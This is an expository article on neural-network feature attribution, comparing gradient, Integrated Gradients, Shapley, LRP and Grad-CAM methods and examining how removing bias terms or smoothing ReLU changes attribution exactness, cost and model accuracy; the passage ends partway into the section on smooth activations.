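# How restricting a neural network's architecture affects the quality and cost of attribution

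## Attribution methods and model expressiveness

A neural network maps an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries of a loan application, to an output, such as a score for the class "dog" or a probability of default. It computes the output through layers of arithmetic, using weights learned from examples. An engineer can print all the weights, often many millions of them, and still not know why one photograph got a high score. Feature attribution, one of the main responses to this problem, takes a network, one input and one output, and gives each input feature a number measuring how much it contributed to that output.

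A contribution is meaningful only in comparison with something, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of signal. For a function f and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output f(x), relative to x′. A black image is a common baseline for photographs. For text, where the network first turns each word into a vector of numbers, the all-zeros vector can serve as the baseline.

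Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied to a trained network that wasn't designed to provide explanations. An inherently interpretable model produces the explanation as part of its own computation, as a linear model does when it multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the products. An intermediate option is to remove one or two of the usual components from an ordinary network, which can allow a standard post-hoc method to compute exact scores or to compute scores faster. The restricted network can no longer represent some functions, and researchers dispute whether this reduces accuracy in practice.

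### The layers of a network

A dense layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant called the bias: zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. A convolution also computes weighted sums, but each covers only a small window of the image, and the weights are the same at every position. Each set of weights produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Activation functions are nonlinear steps between layers. One of them, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the maximum or the average of each window. Normalisation subtracts a mean from a layer's values and divides the results by a standard deviation to keep them in a steady range. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Attention, the core of the transformer networks behind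 language models, replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors at many positions, using weights that the network computes from those vectors.

A network with only dense layers, convolutions, average pooling and skip connections would compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Attribution would then be trivial, since feature i would contribute its coefficient times its value. ReLU, maximum pooling and attention make the network nonlinear, and the methods below handle this nonlinearity in different ways.

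### Gradients and Input×Gradient

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves and the other features stay put. For a linear model it equals the coefficient, so it is the natural stand-in for a coefficient when the model is nonlinear. One backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient for all features together. Input×Gradient then multiplies by the feature's value:

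aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital after ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. Input×Gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the final sum. Both rankings are correct, but only Input×Gradient ranks the investments by their contribution to the output.

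The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ has an interaction between its features. Its output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1), which leaves a change of 1 to divide between the features. The gradient at the input is (x₂, x₁) = (1, 1), so Input×Gradient is also (1, 1), and the scores add up to 2. Each score is reasonable on its own, since setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but together they count the same change twice.

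Attributing a change in output by multiplying each input's change by its derivative can produce a large error. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, where a firm's spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. Using the derivatives at the end point attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the rate, a total of 130.5, but spending rose by only 86.

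Gradients can also assign zero attribution to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2, the gradient and Input×Gradient are both zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Both failures come from reading the slope at a single point. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

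aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + t(x − x′) dt

For the product function, the line runs through the points (t, t). The derivative with respect to x₁ at each point is t, which averages 1/2 over the line, and the same holds for x₂. The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5), which sums to the correct total. For the flat function at x = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. This method takes extra computation because a computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over sample points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

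Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or profit among players. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present; in the simplest version, v(S) is f with the features in S at their actual values and all others at the baseline. Then

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In plainer terms: put the features in a random order, switch them on one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i comes on, and average over all orders. For the product function there are two orders. If x₁ comes first, it changes nothing (1·0 = 0) and x₂ then adds 1; in the other order the roles swap. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

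An exact calculation needs all n! orders, or equivalently the output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. This is infeasible for an arbitrary function on an image of 100 by 100 pixels, where n = 10,000. Sampling a few orders reduces the work, but each order still takes n runs of the network.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the product because it is multilinear, meaning that each variable appears to at most the first power in every term. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods coincide exactly when f is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one, which is a sum of functions of single variables. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where they differ, (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to their values, while Shapley values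 give 170 and 46. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit and Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective, which seems right. The choice of method is therefore a matter of taste for some functions and makes no difference for others, and restricting the architecture can move a network from one group to the other.

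Even the Shapley value has several versions, which differ in how they define a feature's absence. One popular version defines v(S) as the average output over examples that share the input's values on S. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignores seven of its ten features. It gave those seven non-zero scores, while the baseline version gave them zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

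### Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

The methods so far treat the network as a function and need only its outputs or gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works through the layers instead. It starts with the output score, treats that as the relevance of the output neuron, and passes it back one layer at a time. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ and receives the contribution aᵢwᵢₖ from neuron i (activation times weight), the basic rule sends back to neuron i the share

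Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

and the relevance of neuron i is the sum of the shares that reach it. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and two incoming contributions, 3 and −1. The denominator is 2, so the inputs get 15 and −5. The total stays at 10, and this conservation holds from layer to layer down to the input features. The whole procedure costs about as much as one gradient.

A rule that conserves relevance can still be a poor one. Bach and colleagues point out that distributing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions conserves the total but gives every feature the same sign as the output, so no feature can count as evidence against a class. The basic rule avoids this problem, but when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large.

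Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks for images and scores regions, not pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and compute one weight per map, the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z positions. They then add up the weighted maps and drop whatever is negative:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

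For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. The values do not sum to the class score.

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), that depends on a restricted architecture. CAM requires the network to average each of its last feature maps into one number and to compute the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers, with nothing in between. One can then swap the order of the two sums,

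y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ

and the inner sum on the right is the exact contribution of position (i, j) to the score, up to the constant 1/Z. VGG-16 ends in several dense layers, so it has to give them up and go through training again. Selvaraju and colleagues report the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 30.38% to 33.40%. The location of objects hardly improved in return. Counting only the top prediction, CAM failed to place the object correctly in 57.20% of images and Grad-CAM on the unrestricted network in 56.51%; counting the top five, CAM did slightly better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Three points of accuracy thus bought an exact decomposition and nothing clear on this test. That is one network and one restriction, however, and a severe one.

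### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separates the errors of an attribution method from the errors of the network it explains. Their requirements are these:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity, which has two parts. (a) If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (b) A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
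- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, whatever their internal structure.
- Linearity: the attributions for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

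Completeness implies part (a) of sensitivity. Gradients and Input×Gradient fail part (a), as the flat function shows. LRP fails implementation invariance because its scores depend on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values satisfy all the listed properties.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that methods that integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and part (b) of sensitivity, and that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. The first claim rests on a theorem about dividing costs among the users of a shared service, which assumes that the cost never falls as demand rises. Networks do not meet that condition, and Sun and Sundararajan had earlier written only that they suspected the theorem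 carries over. The second claim does not rule out Shapley values, which average over many paths. Sundararajan and Najmi had to add a further axiom to single out any one method, and the axiom was different for each. The shared axioms are therefore useful for ruling methods out but poor for choosing among the rest.

Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property than completeness, which no attribution method can satisfy for every model. It requires the attributions in every set of features to sum to the drop in output from removing that set. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. The scores would have to satisfy a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1, which is impossible because one number per feature can't also represent the interaction between features. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients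 and a form of LRP, meet the stricter property for sets of every size only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and that all of them then give the same attributions. This is the basic reason to expect that restricting a network could improve its attributions.

### Expressiveness

Restricting a network's architecture reduces its expressiveness, the range of functions that a class of models can represent. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define expressiveness by inclusion, so that one class is more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can. The inclusion is strict if the larger class can also approximate a function that the smaller one cannot.

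Additive functions g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) are more expressive than linear functions of two variables, which they include. Every additive function satisfies f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0. For the product x₁·x₂ the same expression equals 1, so no additive model can represent the product, and any additive approximation has an error of at least 1/4 at one of those four points. A large enough ReLU network can approximate the product as closely as one likes. Neither additive nor multilinear functions are more expressive than the other, because x₁² is additive but not multilinear and x₁·x₂ is multilinear but not additive.

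How much accuracy a restricted model loses depends on the task. A model that cannot represent interactions loses none on a task that has no interactions. Ancona and colleagues trained a small dense network to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews and found that all the attribution methods they tried agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the network behaved almost linearly even though it could represent interactions between words.

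The number of parameters is a poor guide to expressiveness. A stack of dense layers with no activation function between them computes only a linear function plus a constant, even if it has a billion weights. Ease of training is also a poor guide. Skip connections make deep networks much easier to train, but a skip connection around a single dense layer adds no new functions, since Wx + x is a dense layer with the weights W + I. A restricted network may therefore score lower than the original because it is less expressive, or because the training settings suited the original but not the restricted network.

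### Faithful, cheap and readable attributions

Gambhir and colleagues present a trade-off between interpretability and expressiveness, with low-dimensional formulas at one end and transformers at the other, and warn that the ranking is subjective. This is partly because "better interpretability" can mean that attributions are more faithful, take less compute, or are easier for a person to read, and restricting the architecture may achieve one of these without the others.

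The amount of computation an attribution method needs is its easiest property to measure. Input×Gradient and LRP take one forward and one backward pass, Integrated Gradients takes dozens or hundreds of passes, and methods that remove features one by one run the network once per feature. Ancona and colleagues mention one such removal method that can take hours for a single image.

Readability is how easily a person can understand an explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) call the mental effort an explanation demands its complexity, and note that reducing it often makes the explanation less faithful. A linear model's attributions for a 10,000-pixel image are exact and take almost no computation, but there are 10,000 of them to read. The coarse map from Grad-CAM is far easier to understand, partly because it leaves out all the evidence against the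 class.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes. It is the hardest of the three to check because people tend to prefer attributions that match their expectations. The deletion test, one of two common tests, removes features in the order of their attributions, usually by setting them to the baseline value, and records how quickly the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may fall only because the network was not trained on such damaged images.

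Ancona and colleagues compared two attribution methods on an image of a handwritten zero by deleting the pixels each ranked highest. Integrated Gradients marked the empty centre of the digit, which looks like a good reason to call it a zero, while a method that blanks out one pixel at a time did not. Deleting the blanking method's top pixels had the larger effect at first, but Integrated Gradients was ahead after about 20 deletions. The more plausible picture, from Integrated Gradients, was therefore less accurate about the effect of single pixels but better at identifying pixels that matter together.

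The localisation test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A variant, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring point lies on the object. Both assume that the network relies only on the object. But in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues also found attribution on the leaf, and the network may have used the leaf.

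## Networks without bias terms

Deleting a network's biases is the smallest change that makes attribution exact. The single-neuron network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows the problem biases cause. Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline, so a complete attribution must sum to 1. The gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), so Input×Gradient gives (1, 1), which sums to 2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the points (t, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. The slope in each input is 0 until t = 1/2 and 1 afterwards, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5), which has the correct sum. Without the bias, the output at (1, 1) is 2, and both methods give (1, 1) because the slope is 1 along the whole line.

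The same error occurs in ReLU networks of any size. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, and everything else is a weighted sum plus a constant. Near that input the network therefore computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the gradient and b is the combined effect of all the biases. Input×Gradient attributions sum to w·x, which leaves out b. Subtracting a fixed constant from the output would not correct the error, because b depends on which ReLUs are on and so carries information about the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites a network that classified more than 30% of test images correctly from the bias term alone on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

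### Homogeneous networks

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that the two methods agree up to a constant factor whenever the network is homogeneous. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if f(αx) = αᵏf(x) for every positive α. The proof has three steps, in which ∂ᵢf(αx) is the derivative of f with respect to feature i, evaluated at αx.

1. Differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, α·∂ᵢf(αx) = αᵏ·∂ᵢf(x).
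2. Divide by α, which gives ∂ᵢf(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹·∂ᵢf(x). The gradient at every point between zero and x is now a known multiple of the gradient at x.
3. Put this into the formula for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ ∂ᵢf(x) dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x)

The integral has a closed form for any k of at least 1, so one backward pass replaces dozens or hundreds. The product x₁·x₂ has degree 2, and halving its Input×Gradient scores of (1, 1) gives the (0.5, 0.5) found earlier. The function (x₁ + x₂)³ has degree 3, and dividing its Input×Gradient scores at (5, 1), which are 540 and 108, by 3 gives 180 and 36, the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

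A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients are identical. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every neuron's sum by the same number, which can't change its sign. The same ReLUs therefore stay on from zero to x, so the gradient is constant along that line. The regions in which such a network is linear are cones with their tips at the origin, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) note in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

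On these networks, Input×Gradient satisfies every axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies, including the first part of sensitivity, which Input×Gradient fails in general. The counterexample, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), needs two biases, so a network without biases cannot represent it.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree in networks without biases. For example, they divide the credit differently for the smaller of two numbers, which a ReLU network can compute without biases as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Removing the biases makes Integrated Gradients exact and quick to compute, but it does not remove interactions between features.

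### Layers that keep a network homogeneous

A network is homogeneous of degree 1 if each of its layers is. Dense and convolutional layers qualify if they have no biases. So do activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Average pooling qualifies because it is linear, maximum pooling because it selects the same element before and after scaling, and skip connections because they only add. Softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, does not qualify, so Hesse and colleagues attribute the score that enters it. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does not qualify either.

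Batch normalisation brings a bias back even when the programmer has switched off the bias in every other layer. During training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of examples, but afterwards it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, with a learned scale γ and shift β:

γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)·z + (β − γμ/σ)

The last bracket is a constant, and it usually remains even if β is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) observed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. One solution is to drop batch normalisation, as a later benchmark of attribution across architectures does. Another is to keep the division by σ and remove the mean and the shift.

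Layer normalisation, common in transformers, divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, so doubling the input leaves its result unchanged and it is homogeneous of degree 0. If a whole network has degree 0, differentiating f(αx) = f(x) with respect to α shows that Input×Gradient sums to zero whatever the output is.

One can detect layers that break the proportionality between input and output by scaling the input and checking whether the output scales by the same factor. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, ran this test on an image-denoising network with leaky ReLU and a batch normalisation that only divides. The relative error was zero or rounding error (below 0.0001), but a single layer normalisation raised it to about 0.9.

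### Accuracy and attributions on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues trained three standard image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class has one of the five highest scores. The last two columns give the average relative difference between a pixel's Input×Gradient score and its Integrated Gradients score.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference in attribution, with biases | Difference in attribution, without |
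|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The remaining differences of up to 1.2% come from approximating the integral with 128 steps; the single gradient gives the exact answer. The differences of 79 to 98% for ordinary networks need a little caution, because the measure divides by each pixel's Integrated Gradients score, so pixels with scores near zero have a large influence. Even so, the two methods clearly gave different attributions on these networks.

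Removing the bias terms lowers accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 points. The ResNet-50 figure understates the full loss from the restriction, because the networks with and without biases were both a variant that uses carefully chosen initial weights to train without batch normalisation. The figure therefore excludes the accuracy lost by removing batch normalisation.

An independent test found a similar loss of accuracy. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, measured top-1 accuracy, averaged over three training runs. Removing biases lowered accuracy most on ImageNet, the hardest of the four tasks, where a ResNet-50 fell from 75.37% to 73.82%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller ResNet fell from 67.62% to 67.33%. On two easier sets of small images, the differences were below 0.2 points, and one favoured the network without biases.

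Hesse and colleagues also tested the attributions by gradually blurring each image's pixels in the order of their scores. One of their four measures blurs the least important pixels first, and a good attribution keeps the class score high for as long as possible. On AlexNet without biases, Input×Gradient reached 7.38 on this measure, the same as Integrated Gradients with 128 gradient evaluations. The plain gradient reached 3.87 and random scores 3.81. Input×Gradient also did better than the plain gradient on two of the other measures. The fourth blurs the most important pixels first, and a good attribution makes accuracy drop quickly. On that measure, Input×Gradient did slightly worse, with 11.68 against the plain gradient's 11.25 (lower is better).

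Integrated Gradients on the ordinary AlexNet scored better on all four measures than either method on the restricted one. On the measure that keeps the most important pixels sharp for longest, for example, average accuracy was 25.22% on the ordinary network and about 21.8% on the restricted one. Part of this gap may reflect the networks themselves, since random scores also did slightly worse on the restricted one (13.52% against 14.12%). The results support the claim that removing the biases reduces computation, because one gradient can then replace 128. They don't show that it makes the best available attribution more faithful. Hesse and colleagues also didn't score Input×Gradient on the ordinary AlexNet, so the results don't show how much the restriction improved that method.

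### Training with attribution priors

Fast attribution matters most when training requires attributions at every step. An attribution prior is a term added to the training objective that penalises unwanted attributions, such as any reliance on a feature the model should ignore. Computing Integrated Gradients for every example at every step would multiply the training time.

Hesse and colleagues tested a small network without bias terms on NHANES I, an American health survey, predicting from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. They drew 200 training sets of 100 people each and used a prior that rewards a network for concentrating its attribution on few features, which helps when data are scarce. Using Input×Gradient with this network produced better predictions than the other methods that compute one gradient per training step. The main alternative, Expected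 Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data. It needed about 32 sampled baselines per step to match this result and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute that advantage to the fixed baseline and missing biases of their own method.

Without any prior, removing the biases had almost no effect on the predictions. This may be partly because the survey answers were one-hot encoded, with a column for each possible answer that holds 1 if that answer was given and 0 otherwise. If the data include all of a question's columns, they always sum to 1, and the first layer can use them to reproduce a bias. Continuous measurements would be a harder test.

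Hesse and colleagues timed training steps of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A step took 1.12 seconds with Expected Gradients and 32 baselines, about 130 times as long as the 0.0086 seconds it took with Input×Gradient. Input×Gradient also reduced memory use from 14.57 to 4.21 gigabytes. The timings cover 100 steps with two images at a time, and they measure only speed. The number of baselines comes from the survey experiment, and an ImageNet network might need more or fewer.

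### What the restriction rules out

A homogeneous network must output zero for a zero input, so a homogeneous classifier gives every class the same probability on an all-zero image. Geng and colleagues regard this as an advantage because such an image contains no evidence for any class, and they found that several leading image classifiers favour particular classes on it. In a regression task, an output of zero for a zero input can be wrong. A deep network without biases, like a linear model without an intercept, cannot fit a function that is nonzero at the origin.

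The output must also be proportional to the input along every ray from the origin. Doubling every entry in a loan application doubles the score, even if that makes no sense for a feature such as age. If two points on the same ray belong to different classes, no such network can separate them with a threshold at zero. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that with a single input feature, a ReLU network without biases can compute only two half-lines that meet at zero, however deep it is. It therefore cannot represent a risk that stays flat until the age of 60 and rises afterwards.

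With more features, networks without biases can compute a much wider range of functions, but that range depends on depth. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of terms a·ReLU(w·x). Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, this sum is a linear part plus a part that is the same at x and −x. In an odd function, one with f(−x) = −f(x), the second part must be zero, so the function is linear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) state this result in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, and *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) also finds that two-layer networks without biases cannot approximate every function. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, a workshop version of the work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that deeper networks without biases are more expressive.

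Removing bias terms suits images because a photograph with lower contrast still shows the same object. When Geng and colleagues multiplied every pixel by 0.1, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 75.37% to 47.27%, while the version without biases stayed at 73.82%. Lower contrast shrinks that version's class scores, which makes it less confident, but does not change their order. Training ordinary networks on scaled copies of the images gave them much of this robustness, making them roughly comparable to the networks without biases down to a scaling factor of 0.01.

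The closed formula also fixes the baseline at zero, so features close to zero tend to get small scores. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour from each image, zero represents that colour, not black. An engineer who prefers another baseline can subtract it from all inputs before training, but cannot try several on the trained network with one gradient each. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation as a reason to use polynomial networks, which allow exact attribution from any baseline. Hesse and colleagues advise checking whether each model can do without biases, since they cannot guarantee that the loss from removing them will always be small.

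### Denoising

In image denoising, removing the biases can improve the results as well as the explanation. The task is to recover a clean image from a noisy one, y, so the network has one output per pixel and f(y) = Ay + b, where A is now a matrix. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues measured the size of b at different noise levels. It was small within the training range and grew very rapidly beyond it, where the results also deteriorated badly. They then removed all additive constants, including those in batch normalisation, from four architectures. The versions without biases kept working outside their training range, while the ordinary versions degraded sharply. One bias-free network still performed well at a noise level of 90 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) after training only on levels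 up to 10.

Without b, each output pixel is exactly the sum of the noisy pixels multiplied by the weights in its row of A. Mohan and colleagues plotted these rows and found that they compute local averages that adapt to the image. The weights spread over smooth areas, stop at edges, and cover a wider area as the noise increases. Training produced the kind of denoising filter an engineer would design by hand.

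Networks without bias terms are still in use. Markou's has 0.82 million parameters and was trained on noise levels up to about 64. Its quality declined smoothly at levels of 150 and 200. On four standard test sets, it matched or beat two older networks of similar size but trailed recent networks with 15 to 39 times as many parameters by about 0.3 to 1.7 decibels. Markou trained no version with biases, so it is unclear whether omitting them contributed to the gap with the larger networks.

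### Attributing to the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and give them attributions of their own. A bias b acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. With these extra inputs included, a ReLU network has no biases left, and the result for degree 1 applies to the enlarged input:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the features contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, which sum to the output of 1. Computing this decomposition takes one backward pass and doesn't change the network or its accuracy. Sarpong and Commey point out that the contributions sum to f(x), which includes the output at zero, whereas completeness requires a sum of f(x) − f(0).

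When biases also receive attribution, part of the output is assigned to neurons instead of features. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the only feature gets nothing and one of the biases gets the entire output. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, turns these attributions into a picture. The bias terms of a convolution form a grid like the image, so FullGrad can take the absolute values of these grids, rescale and enlarge them, and add them to the Input×Gradient map. The result no longer sums to the output, and it omits the biases of dense layers. FullGrad did better than Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM in two removal tests, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100. Taking absolute values made the results worse on a handwritten-digit task that depends on the sign of the evidence, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the processing to suit the application.

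They also prove that ordinary networks cannot avoid some such compromise. Within one linear region, a network with D features computes a linear function with D weights and a constant, and D scores cannot encode D + 1 numbers. Feature scores therefore cannot both depend only on the linear function that applies at x and fully account for the output. Integrated Gradients lacks the first property. In their example, the slopes are (1, 3) near zero and (3, 1) further out. The method ranks x₁ first at (4, 4) but x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), although the slopes are (3, 1) at both points. The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks without biases, because their constant is always zero.

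### Language models

Many open language models have no biases in their linear layers, but their activation functions, normalisation and attention still make them far from homogeneous. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, adapts the approach of Mohan and colleagues by computing the gradient with the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each activation held constant. This does not change the model's output. The altered gradient, unlike the ordinary one, reproduces the output vector when multiplied by the input, with a relative error of about one in a million on models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

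This exactness is weaker than that of a ReLU network without biases, where the true gradient already accounts for the output. Because the attention weights are frozen, a word gets no credit for redirecting attention to another word. The choice of what to freeze is partly arbitrary. The Llama activation multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing the other, together with the nonlinear factor inside the first, would give the same output but a different matrix, and hence different attributions.

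## Smooth activation functions in place of ReLU

The attributions of a network without bias terms can sum exactly to its output and still change abruptly when the input barely moves. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use a network with two neurons as an example:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At the input (1, −1.01), only the second ReLU is active. The output is 1.421, and Input×Gradient splits it almost equally, with 0.707 for x₁ and 0.714 for x₂. At (1, −0.99), both ReLUs are active and the output is only half a percent lower, at 1.414, but Input×Gradient assigns all of it to x₁. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores because the network is homogeneous.

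The gradient is constant as long as the same ReLUs stay on, and it jumps where one of them switches on or off. In an image classifier, these jumps make the gradient map grainy. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so neighbouring neurons usually receive similar sums. If one sum is 0.01 and the next is −0.01, the first ReLU passes its whole gradient back and the second passes nothing. After many layers, adjacent pixels with nearly the same colour can get very different scores.

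### ReLU blurred with a Gaussian

One remedy is to round off the corner of the ReLU. Convolving ReLU with a Gaussian of width σ replaces its value at z with the average value at z + σu, where u is a standard normal random number with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. ReLU(z + σu) is zero unless u exceeds −z/σ, so the average is

s(z) = ∫ (z + σu) φ(u) du, from u = −z/σ to ∞
  = z·Φ(z/σ) + σ·φ(z/σ)

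The derivative of the blurred ReLU is s′(z) = Φ(z/σ), because the other two terms cancel. With σ = 1, the blurred function has value φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and slope Φ(0) = 0.5 at zero. ReLU is 0 there, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The blurred function's slope rises gradually, from 0.16 at z = −1 to 0.84 at z = 1. Far from zero the two functions are almost equal. At z = 3, for example, the blurred function is 3.0004 and ReLU is 3.

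In practice researchers use softplus, which is cheaper to compute and has nearly the same shape:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz))

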